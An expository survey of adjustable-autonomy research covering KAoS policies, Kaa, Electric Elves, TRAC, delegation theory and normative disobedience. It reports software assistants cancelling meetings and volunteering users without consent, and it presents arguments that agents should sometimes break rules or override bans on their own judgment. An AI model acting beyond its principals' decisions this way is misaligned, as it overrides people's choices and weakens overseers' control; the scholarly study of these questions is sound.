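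Suppose a software update enables the vacuum cleaner to order its own dust bags. The owner has no policy about shopping because the cleaner could never shop before. The permissive default lets it start spending money immediately, while the restrictive default stops it from ordering anything until the owner gives permission. The restrictive default is safer here, but it would also stop the cleaner from using a new, quieter motor setting, and the owner might have to approve a dozen harmless features.

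If a policy writer forgets to cover an action, the permissive default lets the agent take it though nobody chose to allow it, and the first sign of the oversight may be the damage. The restrictive default blocks the action, which makes the agent less useful, but somebody is likely to notice and can correct the policy with one edit. The restrictive default therefore makes more sense where a single wrong action could do serious harm, and the permissive one where most actions are harmless and interruptions are a bigger problem than mistakes.

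The software's vocabulary might not cover everything a robot can do. If it lacks "order goods", the owner can't write a policy that names that action. Under a permissive default, the order goes through. A restrictive default stops the order only if the guard also blocks commands it can't translate.

By default, the guards on the robots allowed actions unrelated to any current policy, with no noticeable delay. The researchers could still restrict part of a robot's behaviour. During a 2008 exercise, robots could not act on requests from just anyone. Further policies allowed requests from their team leader or people higher in the chain of command, as well as actions that a robot initiated itself. When one team leader tried to use a robot from outside the team, the software blocked the request. The leader had to ask the commander, who assigned the robot to that team, and the same request then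 succeeded.

### Kaa, software that adjusted autonomy by itself

All these edits need a person who is available and has time to think. Bradshaw and colleagues built Kaa, short for "KAoS adjustable autonomy", for times when there is no such person. They introduced it in *Kaa* (2005) and demonstrated it in Navy-sponsored research on clearing mines.

Kaa used an influence diagram, which links the available decisions to uncertain events and to the value of each outcome. From such a diagram, software can calculate the expected utility of each decision, the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities:

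EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s)

Here a is a possible adjustment, s is an outcome, P(s | a) is the probability of that outcome if the software makes the adjustment, and U(a, s) is the value of that outcome given the adjustment. Making no adjustment is one of the options, so Kaa changed an agent's autonomy only if a change had a higher expected value than making none.

A companion program called Kab, for "KAoS adaptive backup", worked out ways around common failures. For example, when a robot's camera failed, Kab could propose using sonar or another robot. According to Johnson and colleagues in 2008, Kaa then weighed the costs and benefits of all feasible options, including suspending the obligation.

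The requirement to warn before moving makes a good worked example. Suppose a robot's beeper breaks. The robot is still able to drive and no policy forbids it, but it can't give the required warning, so it stays where it is. Say that reaching the next search area is worth 10 and hitting a person is worth −1,000. With invented probabilities for a busy site, the options compare like this:

| Option | Chance of hitting someone | Cost of the option itself | Expected utility |
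|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a repair | None | 0 | 0 |
| Waive the warning once | 2% | 0 | −10.2 |
| Flash the lights instead | 0.2% | 1 | 7.0 |
| Bring a second robot to beep | 0.1% | 5 | 4.0 |

Flashing the lights scores highest. If the policy requires only a "warning", the robot can do this without any change to its obligations, but if the policy requires a "beep", Kaa would have to replace one duty with another. On an empty beach, if the chance of hitting someone is one in ten thousand without a warning and one in a hundred thousand with lights, waiving the warning scores higher (9.9) than flashing the lights (9.0). A fixed policy would have to cover both places in advance, while Kaa could use the same calculation in each.

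In the Navy project, a robot that couldn't classify an object on the seabed or beach well enough had to get help. Suppose the operator is busy with another robot, and waiting carries a penalty of 10, while mistaking a mine for a rock carries a penalty of 10,000. Considering only that mistake, Kaa should let the robot decide alone if its chance of missing a mine is below 10/10,000, or one in a thousand. If the chance is one in a hundred, the expected penalty is 100, so waiting is much better.

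Kaa might find an option with a lower expected cost than either. Suppose a second robot with a different sensor can inspect the object at a cost of 3, reducing the chance of a missed mine to one in five thousand. The expected cost is then 3 for the inspection plus 2 for the remaining risk of a missed mine, a total of 5, which is half the cost of waiting. Kaa would permit the robots to classify this object together, and the usual requirement to get the operator's help would apply to the next one.

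These results depend heavily on the input numbers. Someone has to decide how bad a missed mine is and estimate how often a sensor errs in murky water. If the true chance of a missed mine after two inspections is one in a thousand, the second robot's option has a cost of 13 and waiting is better after all. De Winter and Dodou's doubt about calculating a driver's workload also applies to Kaa whenever its estimates come from a few trials in good conditions.

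This is one reason to put Kaa itself under policy. In 2006, Johnson and colleagues described its adjustments as limited and consistent with human-defined policies. If Kaa could change any rule whenever it calculated a benefit, no prohibition would be binding, and an error in one probability could lead it to override a safety rule. Operators would also lose the assurance that policies are meant to provide.

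KAoS already had a way to control changes to its policies. Jung and colleagues divided actions into ordinary ones, such as moving or communicating, and "policy actions", which concern the operation of KAoS. An administrator could therefore write policies about changing policies in the same form as any others. For example, Kaa might be allowed to waive a warning for one journey but not to lift a speed limit. This permission would let Kaa step in, but policies alone don't determine who should take the initiative.

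In a project on security robots for transport, an operator had closed an area to robots. When Kaa detected a fire there, it overrode the ban once, for robots that were able to help. The researchers intended the ban to carry an exemption for emergencies, as in "don't enter this area, unless there is an emergency", so the override was not the kind of disobedience that policies are meant to prevent. People had decided that a fire outweighed the ban, and Kaa had to recognize the fire. In the same project, Kaa switched between prepared sets of permissions as the US government's threat level moved between green, yellow and red. Both uses gave Kaa much less discretion than the mine calculation would, because people had already chosen the response.

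### The evidence that it worked

KAoS was fast enough for practical use even on the computers of its day. Jung and colleagues ran it on a 1.2 GHz Pentium III with 640 MB of memory. Loading the core vocabulary, which had more than 100 classes and 60 properties, took less than 16 seconds and happened mainly at start-up. A query took a few milliseconds. Adding a policy usually took less than 340 milliseconds, so an operator's rule change could enter the system in well under a second.

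The robot projects also showed that the approach worked on physical machines. In the largest, the 2008 exercise, two people and five robots found and caught an intruder on a cluttered Navy pier. The robots had different equipment, and the people talked to them in ordinary language. The commander formed two teams, appointed their leaders and later changed the teams' membership, while policies governed notifications, orders and the wireless network.

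Success in a planned exercise is weak evidence that policies work better than other methods of control. Neither the 2006 nor the 2008 paper compares the system with robots under conventional control, counts errors or measures the operators' workload. Johnson and colleagues wrote in 2006 that they next planned to develop quantitative metrics for the benefits of policy-based control, but the 2008 paper reports no such measurements and describes the pier exercise as valuable experience.

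Smets and colleagues ran a pilot experiment in 2010 with KAoS and a program that simulates how people work, to show that designers could systematically test their requirements for a future Mars crew. The policies were part of the test equipment, so the pilot did not test whether they improved a crew's performance.

Other researchers have since run controlled experiments on adjustable autonomy in general. In a cooperative task in a simulated workspace, teams of people and AI agents performed best when the agent adjusted its autonomy to the situation rather than keeping it fixed. Participants also rated the adjusting agent as the most intelligent. This supports changing autonomy during a task, but the experiment used its own rules for when to change it, so it did not test whether KAoS-style policies are a good way to make the changes.

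## The view that autonomy is control over decisions

KAoS adjusted autonomy by changing which actions were open to an agent. Other researchers at the time thought autonomy depended on who makes a given decision. Suppose a rover is permitted to drive to either of two ridges, but mission control always picks which one. On the IHMC account, the rover has two discretionary actions until the order arrives. On the other view, it never has autonomy over the choice, because mission control always makes it.

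### Shares in a decision

In *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, Barber and Martin (2002) start from the common idea that autonomy is freedom from human control. They widen it to include freedom from control by other agents, since people may have little to do with any one agent in a large group of software agents. They distinguish three ways others can intervene: changing an agent's surroundings, influencing its beliefs by giving it information, and taking part in deciding how it pursues its goals. They define autonomy in terms of the third, so the less others take part in deciding how an agent pursues a goal, the more autonomy it has with respect to that goal.

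This definition and the IHMC account treat a locked door differently. On the IHMC account, a robot that can't get through a door has fewer possible actions and so less wiggle room. For Barber and Martin, the locked door affects only the robot's surroundings, and the robot keeps its autonomy because it still works out its own route. That seems right for one door, but less so if someone locks every door except one and so chooses the route. Barber and Martin accept that the kinds of intervention are hard to separate, and suggest classifying each intervention by its main effect. An order, for example, also changes an agent's beliefs, but it mainly gives the agent a new task.

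On this view, an agent's autonomy is relative to a goal, which helps with an old argument about thermostats. A thermostat keeps a room within a temperature range by itself but doesn't choose the range, so it is autonomous for the first goal and not for the second. People who disagree about whether thermostats are autonomous in general are disagreeing about which goal matters more.

An agent's autonomy can also be a share of the control over a decision. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) describes a scheme from Barber's group in which agents divide votes among themselves, and an agent's votes determine its influence over a decision. If three rovers with one vote each have to choose a ridge, each has a third of the control. But votes are only a rough measure of control, because a rover with three of five votes wins every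 majority decision and so has all of the control with 60% of the votes.

While running, agents of this kind can change who makes the decisions about a goal and who has to carry them out. Adjusting autonomy then means reassigning decisions, which can leave the list of permitted actions unchanged. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* takes a similar approach to present-day agents, defining five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

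### An office assistant that learned when to act alone

Scerri and colleagues put the decision view into practice with Electric Elves, a team of software assistants at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute. Each researcher had an agent named Friday. The Fridays rescheduled meetings when people ran late, volunteered their users to give talks, ordered lunch and posted users' locations on a web page. They contacted people through office computers, mobile phones and Palm handhelds.

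Friday's most common and most difficult decision was whether a user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew better than Friday did, but constant questions would be a nuisance, and someone stuck in traffic might not answer. Meanwhile, colleagues could be waiting in the meeting room.

The first version of Friday learned from examples. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A learning program called C4.5 turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching series of questions about a situation. One tree selected an action, and the other determined whether Friday should take that action itself or leave the decision to the user.

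Early tests went well, but a Friday that had left a decision to its user would wait for the answer indefinitely, even while everyone else was waiting too. The researchers added a time limit, so that Friday acted alone if the user hadn't replied within five minutes. This helped, but once the system ran around the clock it made some serious mistakes:

- Tambe's Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples.
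- Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out and forced a choice.
- One Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It applied a learned rule correctly, but the rule took no account of the nuisance to everyone else.
- Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation that he was unwilling to give, again after generalising too far and reaching the time limit.

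In IHMC terms, these actions were all achievable, since the Fridays were able to take them and nothing forbade them. A policy could have blocked each one. A ban on cancelling meetings would have saved the director's meeting, and a cap on delays would have stopped the fiftieth postponement. But someone would have had to foresee the problem, and the ban on cancelling would also have blocked cancellations that people wanted.

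Scerri and colleagues attribute the failures to rigid handovers. Friday passed a decision to the user once and either left it there or took it back at a fixed time, without weighing the harm of a wrong decision against the harm of a longer wait.

### Planning when to decide, ask or delay

The second version of Friday planned its handovers as sequences of steps. Scerri and colleagues write these sequences in letters. A means the agent decides, H means it asks the human, and D means it changes the arrangements to buy time, here by delaying the meeting. For example, H(5)A means the agent asks the user, waits up to five minutes and then decides alone. The first version used this sequence every time it asked.

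To compare sequences, the researchers estimated how good each party's decision would be, how likely the user was to reply by a given time, how much waiting would cost the group, and what a delay would cost and gain. Without a delay, the value of a decision at time t is

EU(t) = EQ(t) − W(t)

where EQ(t) is the expected quality of the decision and W(t) is the cost of having waited until then. The value of a whole sequence is the average of these values over all the times at which a reply might come, weighted by their probabilities, less the cost of any delays.

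In an example with invented numbers, a decision by the user is worth 10, and one by Friday is worth 4 on average because Friday is more often wrong. A user at a desk has a 60% chance of replying within five minutes. Waiting lowers the value to the group by 1 if the reply comes in that time and by 2 if it doesn't. If Friday asks first and decides alone only when no reply comes, the expected value is 0.6 × (10 − 1) + 0.4 × (4 − 2) = 6.2, compared with 4 for deciding at once.

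If the user hasn't replied after five minutes, Friday could also delay the meeting and ask once more. If the delay lowers the value by 1.5 and the extra five minutes of waiting doesn't lower it, this option is worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 − 2 − 1.5), or about 7.0. The table adds a case in which the delay lowers the value by 5, because the meeting is a lecture in a full hall. It also adds a case in which the user is away and has only a 10% chance of replying in each five minutes.

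| Sequence | At desk, small meeting | At desk, full lecture hall | Away, small meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ask, then decide | 6.2 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
| Ask, delay, ask again, then decide | 7.0 | 5.6 | 1.9 |

A different sequence is best in each column, although Friday's abilities and permissions are the same in all three.

Real meetings involve many more possibilities, because users move about and time passes. The researchers therefore used a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a series of choices with uncertain results. It lists the possible states of a situation, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and the reward or penalty for each step. The next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state has to include anything from the past that still matters, such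 as how often Friday has already delayed the meeting.

For Friday, a state included who controlled the decision, where the user was, how long remained until the meeting and whether the user had replied. Each meeting had 2,800 states, mainly because the researchers divided time very finely. A standard procedure called value iteration then produced a table of the best action in every state. (Mathematicians call such a table a policy, but it is not a policy in the KAoS sense.) The procedure gives each state a provisional value, recalculates that value from the states that could follow, and repeats this until the values barely change. One table had Friday ask the user, wait if no reply came and, in a later state, delay the meeting by 15 minutes without asking again.

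The penalties in this process addressed the earlier mistakes. A wrong cancellation carried a heavy penalty, so Friday asked before cancelling. Each further delay of the same meeting carried a larger penalty than the one before, which made one long delay better than several short ones. The researchers gave a fourth delay an infinite penalty, which effectively banned it.

Users also wanted to set their own bans. Some forbade Friday to move meetings to lunchtime, and a user could also stop it from acting alone in the last five minutes before a meeting. The planning software removed every forbidden action, along with any action that might lead to a state where every option was forbidden. The combined constraints of all the users numbered ten, and in one test they eliminated 1,180 of 2,760 states and cut planning time by 28%. The constraints worked much like KAoS authorizations and obligations,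 except that the agent's own planner applied them.

### Seven months of use

Ten people used Electric Elves heavily from June to December 2000, and the Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, and the Fridays usually made at least half of those delays on their own. The group also chose its speakers by auction, with the Fridays bidding for their users. Software settled five of the seven auctions, and people settled the other two in exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

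Scerri and colleagues report that the second version never repeated the serious mistakes of the first. Its remaining errors were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes earlier than necessary.

Months of everyday work are better evidence than a planned exercise like the one on the Navy pier. But the users belonged to one research group and included the system's developers, and the two versions never ran side by side under the same conditions. Some users also started coming to meetings a minute or two early in case Friday decided they were late and delayed the meeting, which may partly explain why things ran more smoothly. Users also felt they had less privacy because their locations were shown on a web page.

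The researchers' estimates of value show why Friday needed more than one sequence. When the user was in the office and the meeting was small, deciding alone scored 14.8, asking and then deciding scored 41.9, and asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277. When the user was away from the department and would only listen at a large meeting, deciding alone and asking first both scored 14.6. Friday often began with a delay, but its behaviour otherwise matched the best sequence almost exactly. The match confirms that the software followed the model, but the researchers had chosen the model's penalties themselves, including an exponentially growing penalty for waiting.

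They also varied the penalty for delaying a meeting and counted the states in which Friday would ask its user. As the penalty grew, this number rose and then fell. When the penalty is small, a mistake does little harm and Friday can act alone. When it is very large, the right choice is clearly not to delay, so Friday again has little reason to ask. The user's answer is worth the interruption only between these extremes. A simple rule such as "ask when the stakes are high" would therefore have Friday interrupt people when their answer was unlikely to change its decision.

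For the auctions, however, a simple rule was enough. The meetings and the pattern of bids hardly varied, so the researchers replaced the decision process with three lines of code that waited a set time for the human team leader and then let the agent decide. Tested on the records of three past auctions, the short program would have closed the auctions with 26%, 20% and 23% of the available time left, compared with 25%, 14% and 29% for the full process. Elaborate planning seems worthwhile only if the costs or the chance of a reply change from one decision to the next.

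The model also had some success outside the office. Goodrich and colleagues had tested four ways of controlling robots and measured how performance fell as the operator neglected them. Scerri and colleagues translated each method into a sequence of handovers, and the model's curves had the same general shape as the measured ones. This is modest support, because they made the translation after seeing the results.

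### Telling an agent when to ask

Electric Elves calculated when to ask, whereas Myers and Morley (2001), in *Directing Agent Communities*, had people specify this in advance. Their framework, TRAC (Taskable Reactive Agent Communities), was developed at the research institute SRI International. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent may make decisions on its own initiative. These decisions include whether to respond to an event, which plan to use and how to fill in the plan's details, such as a location or a vehicle.

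Agents in TRAC may act alone unless a person has said otherwise. A supervisor can limit this freedom with a permission requirement, such as "Obtain permission before abandoning survey tasks" for tasks above a certain priority. The agent chooses an action, and the supervisor approves or refuses it. A consultation requirement, such as "Consult when selecting locations for staging bases", leaves the choice to the supervisor. Either requirement can depend on circumstances. For example, an agent may have to consult only while it has radio contact.

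KAoS could express a permission requirement as a ban that ends on approval, like the ban on the vacuum cleaner entering a new room. Consultation fits the three sets less well. Suppose a truck could set up a base at any of five sites, and the supervisor is supposed to choose one. A policy writer could forbid all five and then permit the chosen site. The truck would end up in the right place, but the policies would not record that the choice was the supervisor's to make.

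Myers and Morley tried out the framework in TIGER, a prototype in which simulated trucks and helicopters gathered information after a hurricane in Central America. An agent's interpreter, the program that selects and runs its plans, enforced the permission requirements. It ranked the plans that suited the situation and checked whether the top one needed permission. If so, it requested the supervisor's permission, and if the supervisor refused, it moved on to the next plan.

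Suppose a truck is surveying a bridge when a medical emergency occurs nearby. Its top plan is to abandon the survey and help, but this needs the supervisor's permission, and the supervisor refuses. Its next plan is to postpone the survey and help. No requirement covers postponing, so the truck drives off without asking again. The supervisor may be glad of this, or may have wanted the survey finished first. As in KAoS, the result depends on how precisely people word their rules.

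Supervisors could also give advice that removed no options, such as to try contacting aid organisations for information before sending vehicles to certain towns. This advice changes the order in which an agent considers its plans. The IHMC sets have no equivalent because they don't rank permitted actions.

### Who adjusts, who decides and who enforces

Researchers from both projects later presented their work together in *Adjustable Autonomy Challenges in Personal Assistant Agents* (Maheswaran, Tambe and colleagues, 2003). They describe adjustable autonomy as the way an agent selects whether it, a human user or another agent should make a decision. They distinguish a user-based version, as in TRAC, from an agent-based version, as in Electric Elves.

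| System | Who starts an adjustment? | Who has the last word? | Who enforces it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| KAoS | An administrator who edits a policy, or Kaa within limits that people set | The people who write the policies | A guard outside the agent's control program |
| TRAC | The supervisor, who states when the agent must ask | The supervisor | The agent's own interpreter |
| Electric Elves | The agent, when its calculation favours a handover | The user, if a reply comes in time; otherwise usually the agent, within the user's constraints | The agent's own planner |

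The IHMC group objected to the last two arrangements on the grounds that limits an agent enforces on itself are only advice. They hold as long as the agent's program works and its author wants them to. In TIGER, a permission requirement applied to a plan only if the plan carried the right label. If a programmer forgot to label a plan as one that abandons a task, the truck would abandon its survey without asking permission.

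The constraints in Electric Elves are stronger than "advice", since Scerri and colleagues proved that their planning algorithm respects them. The proof doesn't cover errors in the program that implements the algorithm, or a sensor that places a user in the office when they are on a train. A guard can also fail when its information is wrong, but it protects against faults in the agent's own program. That protection matters a great deal when strangers wrote the agent or a mistake could kill someone, and much less for an office assistant whose users built it.

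Supporters of the decision view can answer that an outside rule contains no information about whether asking is worth the delay. The vacuum cleaner that asks its owner and enters the study after ten minutes follows H(10)A, almost the same sequence as the first version of Friday. This sequence works for the cleaner because an unwanted visit to a study does little harm. In the model of Scerri and colleagues, such a time limit works well when the agent's decisions are about as good as the user's, but badly when the user's are ten times better. A policy writer could set a different limit for every type of meeting and location, but would have to revise all the limits whenever people's habits changed.

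The same answer applies to TRAC. A supervisor who is busy with one emergency can leave a truck waiting for permission to deal with another. Myers and Morley saw room for a more collaborative arrangement, in which an agent could start a discussion when its instructions got in the way of its goals. Friday's calculation treated each decision separately, but a user who faces six questions at once will probably take longer to answer each.

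A system can use both methods, so the two sides are less opposed than they appear. A guard can block the cancellation of the director's meeting whatever the agent calculates, while a planner works out when to interrupt the user about everything else. Basich (2022) describes a similar combination in later research, where each level of autonomy corresponds to a set of constraints or requirements on what a system does by itself. The two methods still conflict when a rule requires the agent to ask and nobody answers. A strict guard makes the agent wait, while a planner may have it go ahead. The better choice depends on the harm that waiting or going ahead could do, so waiting makes sense for a suspected mine but not usually for a lunch order.

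The IHMC group itself moved towards the decision view with Kaa. Kaa weighed waiting for an operator against letting a robot proceed, much as Friday weighed asking against acting. However, guards outside the robots' control programs still enforced Kaa's decisions.

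## The view that autonomy depends on delegation and on an agent's own goals

Friday could work out when to ask its user and when to act alone, but people had given it the goal of keeping meetings running smoothly. Some researchers thought the source of an agent's goals mattered more for autonomy than who made each decision. One group examined how much a person leaves open when handing a task to an agent. Another held that an agent is autonomous only if it produces its own goals.

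### Delegating steps or results

In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy*, Falcone and Castelfranchi of Italy's National Research Council in Rome traced an agent's autonomy to how someone delegates a task to it. Delegation involves a client and a contractor, either of which can be a person or a program. The client needs or wants something the contractor can do, and includes that action in its own plan.

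A task consists of an action and the result it should bring about. In *closed delegation*, the client specifies the whole action, and the contractor only carries it out. In *open delegation*, the client specifies just the result, or describes the action in general terms, and the contractor works out the rest. Telling a rover to "drive twelve metres north, lower the scoop and close it" is closed delegation, while telling it to "bring back some soil from the crater" is open delegation.

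An instruction can also leave open whether to act. "Call a doctor if her temperature passes 39 degrees" gives a carer an exact condition, whereas "call a doctor if necessary" leaves the carer to decide what counts as necessary.

Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that open delegation is convenient for clients who lack time or skill, and often necessary because clients know too little about where the contractor will work. Mission controllers who have never seen the crater floor, for example, can't say exactly where the scoop should go. Some openness is unavoidable, because an autonomous agent must at least monitor and adapt its own movements.

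The client can also choose to check the result itself, leave the check to the contractor, give it to a third agent or skip it. A rover that decides whether its soil sample is good enough has more autonomy than one that must send a photograph to Earth for approval. On this theory, the contractor's autonomy grows as the task becomes less specific, as the client leaves it more decisions, and as the client stops checking the result or hands the checking over.

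The IHMC account can represent much of this through the wording of obligations. If the controllers require three particular movements, the rover has no choice of method, but if they require only that it "collect soil", it can choose its route and where to dig. A contractor that changes the terms of its own task is harder to represent. Falcone and Castelfranchi (2001), in *The human in the loop of a delegated agent*, say that a contractor's autonomy depends partly on its freedom to reopen negotiations. An agent in KAoS could ask which changes would make an action acceptable, but only administrators and Kaa could make those changes.

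### Doing more than the client asked, or something else

A contractor that understands why the client wants a task done may do more than the client asked, or something different. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish five levels of help. Suppose Ana asks her software assistant to book the 9:00 train to Rome, where she has a meeting at noon.

| Level | What the contractor does | The assistant's response |
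|---|---|---|
| Literal help | Exactly what the client asked | Books the 9:00 train |
| Overhelp | More than the client asked, without changing the client's plan | Books the 9:00 train and a taxi from the station |
| Critical help | Achieves the result in a different way | Finds that engineering works will delay the 9:00 until after noon, and books the 8:00 |
| Critical overhelp | Changes the plan and also does more | Books the 8:00 train and a taxi |
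| Hyper-critical help | Serves an interest the client had overlooked, without fully delivering the task | Sees that Ana would miss her daughter's concert that evening, and arranges for her to join the meeting by video |

If the 9:00 is running late, literal help gets Ana the ticket she asked for, but she misses the start of her meeting. Critical help gets her there on time. Hyper-critical help could delight her, or infuriate her if she had already told her daughter she couldn't come.

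Falcone and Castelfranchi acknowledge this risk. The more intelligent and autonomous an agent is, the less passively it obeys and the more likely it is to do something the client didn't expect. They call the resulting disputes collaborative conflicts, because the contractor is trying to help. Its initiative may upset other people's arrangements, for example if a colleague planned to rehearse a presentation with Ana on the 9:00. The contractor may also be wrong about the result, since Ana might know that the 8:00 stops on the far side of the city. Or the client may simply feel that the contractor had no right to change the task.

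Permissions directly address only the last of these conflicts. Suppose Ana's policies permit the assistant to buy any rail ticket and require it to book the 9:00. Booking the 8:00 is permitted but leaves the obligation unmet, so under the IHMC account, the more useful response counts as a failure. If Ana had required the assistant to get her to Rome by noon, then of the two trains, only the 8:00 would meet the obligation. Neither description includes the concert, because the sets contain the assistant's options, not Ana's interests.

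### Environmental, social and deontic autonomy

Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, had already distinguished between autonomy from the environment and autonomy from other agents. Researchers also speak of deontic autonomy, the freedom that rules leave an agent. Bradshaw and colleagues proposed that their own sets could express all three kinds of autonomy.

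| Kind of autonomy | What it means | Where the IHMC authors placed it |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | The surroundings do not dictate what the agent does | The range of possible actions, which shrinks as outside inputs determine more of the agent's behaviour |
| Social | The agent does not depend on other agents | What it can achieve alone, compared with what it can achieve only with others |
| Deontic | Rules leave the agent a choice | The range of permissions and obligations |

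The placement of environmental autonomy is the least convincing. A robot that always drives towards the brightest lamp in the room has little autonomy from its environment, because the light triggers its behaviour directly. An agent with beliefs and goals could respond to the same lamp in different ways. But the IHMC definition counts an action as possible if any actor could plausibly perform it, and the robot's motors could easily carry it away from the lamp. Driving away therefore remains possible, and the robot's set of possible actions is no smaller than it would be if the robot ignored lamps.

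Social autonomy fits the IHMC sets better, but they leave out its connection with goals. *Founding Autonomy* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2004) treats autonomy as a relation, in which an agent is autonomous from someone else with respect to a particular resource and goal. A rover without a laboratory depends on the lander for chemical analysis only if it has a goal that needs the analysis. If a second lander with a laboratory arrives, the rover depends less on the first, even though it still can't analyse soil alone. The IHMC sets record which actions need a partner, but not why the agent would want to perform them or how easily it could replace the partner.

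Castelfranchi and Falcone also observe that joining a group or organization restricts an agent but may give it new powers and resources. The IHMC sets represent both effects well. A rover that joins a team may lose permission to roam but gain jointly achievable actions, such as loading a heavy crate with the lander's crane.

Deontic autonomy corresponds closely to the sets of actions an agent is permitted and obligated to take. But these sets don't capture the agent's own attitude to the rules, since a policy applies whether or not the agent has a reason to follow it. A theory can include that attitude only if the agent has goals before anyone delegates a task to it.

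### Goals from an agent's own motivations

Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish executive autonomy (carrying out a plan that someone else has specified), planning autonomy (choosing the plan) and goal autonomy (having or finding goals). They set goal autonomy aside to study delegation, but Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe, in *Autonomy*, make it the defining feature of an autonomous agent.

Luck and colleagues use the word "agent" for anything that serves a goal. A knife is an object with abilities, such as cutting, and it becomes a diner's agent when the diner uses it to cut a steak. But if every agent got its goals from another agent, the chain would never end. Some agents must therefore generate their own goals, and they call only these autonomous. In their formal definitions, an object has abilities, an agent is an object that also has goals, and an autonomous agent is an agent that also has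 motivations.

A motivation is a lasting desire or preference that gives rise to goals without describing any particular state of affairs. In their example, greed is a motivation, and robbing a bank is a goal it might produce. They write a motivation as a triple ⟨m, v, b⟩, where m is its kind, v is its strength and b records whether the strength is fixed.

Suppose a rover has the motivations ⟨curiosity, 0.6, true⟩ and ⟨hunger, 0.2, false⟩, and the stronger one controls its behaviour. In the morning curiosity is stronger, so the rover sets itself the goal of examining an odd-looking rock. As its battery drains, its hunger rises to 0.7 and it adopts the goal of recharging. Nobody gave it either goal. In the full model, the agent selects from a store of known goals those that would best satisfy its motivations, while avoiding any incompatible with the goals it already has.

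Autonomy in this sense is absolute, because an agent either can or cannot generate its own goals. Depending on others doesn't reduce it. A researcher who needs a colleague's help to finish a paper is still autonomous, and so is the colleague, who may refuse. An autonomous agent can even decide to submit to someone else's authority if this serves its interests, as people do when they defer to a doctor.

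If this is right, "adjustable autonomy" is a misleading name. When controllers raise a rover's driving limit, the rover becomes more independent, but this doesn't affect whether it can generate goals. Luck and colleagues accept independence as a practical approximation to autonomy because it comes in degrees, but they say that external control of autonomy in the strong sense is impossible by definition. Designers can still guide an agent that is autonomous in the strong sense by choosing its motivations.

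The division between autonomous and non-autonomous agents is less sharp than these definitions suggest. Luck and colleagues explicitly ignore the possibility that goal generation comes in degrees, but an agent that can choose among three stored goals seems less autonomous than one that can invent thousands. The designers may also have supplied the stored goals and the motivations, in which case the agent's goals still come from people, only less directly. That alone can't disqualify the agent, since people don't choose to feel hunger either. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery is low is a harder case, because whether it fits the definition depends on whether someone calls its battery threshold "hunger".

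Luck and colleagues don't recommend self-generated goals for every machine. They warn that strong autonomy could be very dangerous for controlling tanks or missiles, and that other forms of control may suit safety-critical work better. Their argument is mainly about what autonomy is, while the IHMC group asked how much of it an agent should have.

### Deciding whether to accept a rule

In the late 1990s Rosaria Conte, Castelfranchi and Frank Dignum argued that an autonomous agent should be able to decide whether to accept a norm, a rule about what agents ought to do. It first has to recognise the rule as a norm, partly by considering whether the person who issued it had the authority to do so. It then accepts the norm only if doing so serves one of its existing goals. Even after accepting a norm, the agent may not comply with it, because another goal may be more important.

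A delivery robot might come to a park where a council sign says "No vehicles on the grass". The robot recognises the council's authority and accepts the rule because it wants the council to keep letting it use the park. If a passer-by shouts the same words, the robot may treat them as a request. Later researchers extended this approach to agents that decide which societies to join and when to leave.

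KAoS policies, by contrast, bind an agent whatever its goals. The IHMC sets don't distinguish an order from a rule that agents have agreed to voluntarily.

Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* that agents should be able to break rules. They distinguish norms, which an agent can violate, from constraints, which it cannot. Constraints that cover every desirable and undesirable situation are feasible only in small, controlled environments. Elsewhere, disobeying is sometimes the responsible action. For example, a robot guide dog should refuse the command "forward" if a car is running the red light.

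They describe four kinds of disobedience and a response to each:

| Kind | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to arrive sooner | Penalise it |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because its passenger has a medical emergency | Waive the penalty |
| Civil disobedience | Activists post banned images of breasts to promote cancer checks and change the rule | Penalise it, but record it as a sign that the rule may need reform |
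| Trolling | A car always speeds because its owner wants to show off being able to pay the fines | Penalise it and ignore it when considering reforms |

In the IHMC account, speeding is a performable but forbidden action in all three driving examples. The examples differ in the reasons for speeding, which the sets don't record. A guard that enforced the speed limit would keep the car whose owner is showing off from speeding, but it would also slow down the taxi with the sick passenger.

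An administrator could write an exemption for medical emergencies, like the one for fires in the IHMC group's security project, but it would cover only emergencies that somebody had foreseen. Slavkovik and colleagues rely on the agent's judgment for the rest and assume that agents can give reasons for what they did. But an agent could give false reasons. The design is also conceptual, without a trial to show how often it would sort the cases correctly. Penalties also come too late if the violation kills someone. A guard therefore seems better for rules whose violation could do irreparable harm, and norms for rules with many legitimate exceptions.

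### Two rovers with the same sets

Both views suggest a test for the IHMC account. Suppose two rovers have identical bodies, skills and batteries, and work under the same policies. Each must send a daily report and is otherwise free to photograph rocks, drive to a ridge, scoop up soil or measure the wind. One runs a script in which its programmers fixed the order of these actions. The other is curious and chooses for itself what to investigate.

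Both rovers have the same possible, performable, permitted and obligated actions, and the same four discretionary actions, so they are equally autonomous under the IHMC account. Under Falcone and Castelfranchi's theory, the scripted rover has only executive autonomy, because its programmers left it no decisions about the plan. For Luck and colleagues, only the curious rover is autonomous.

The curious rover and the scripted one could take the same actions in the same order for days if the curious one happens to find rocks more interesting than wind. But when a dust devil, a small whirlwind, appears near the ridge, the scripted rover keeps photographing rocks, while the curious one drives off to investigate.

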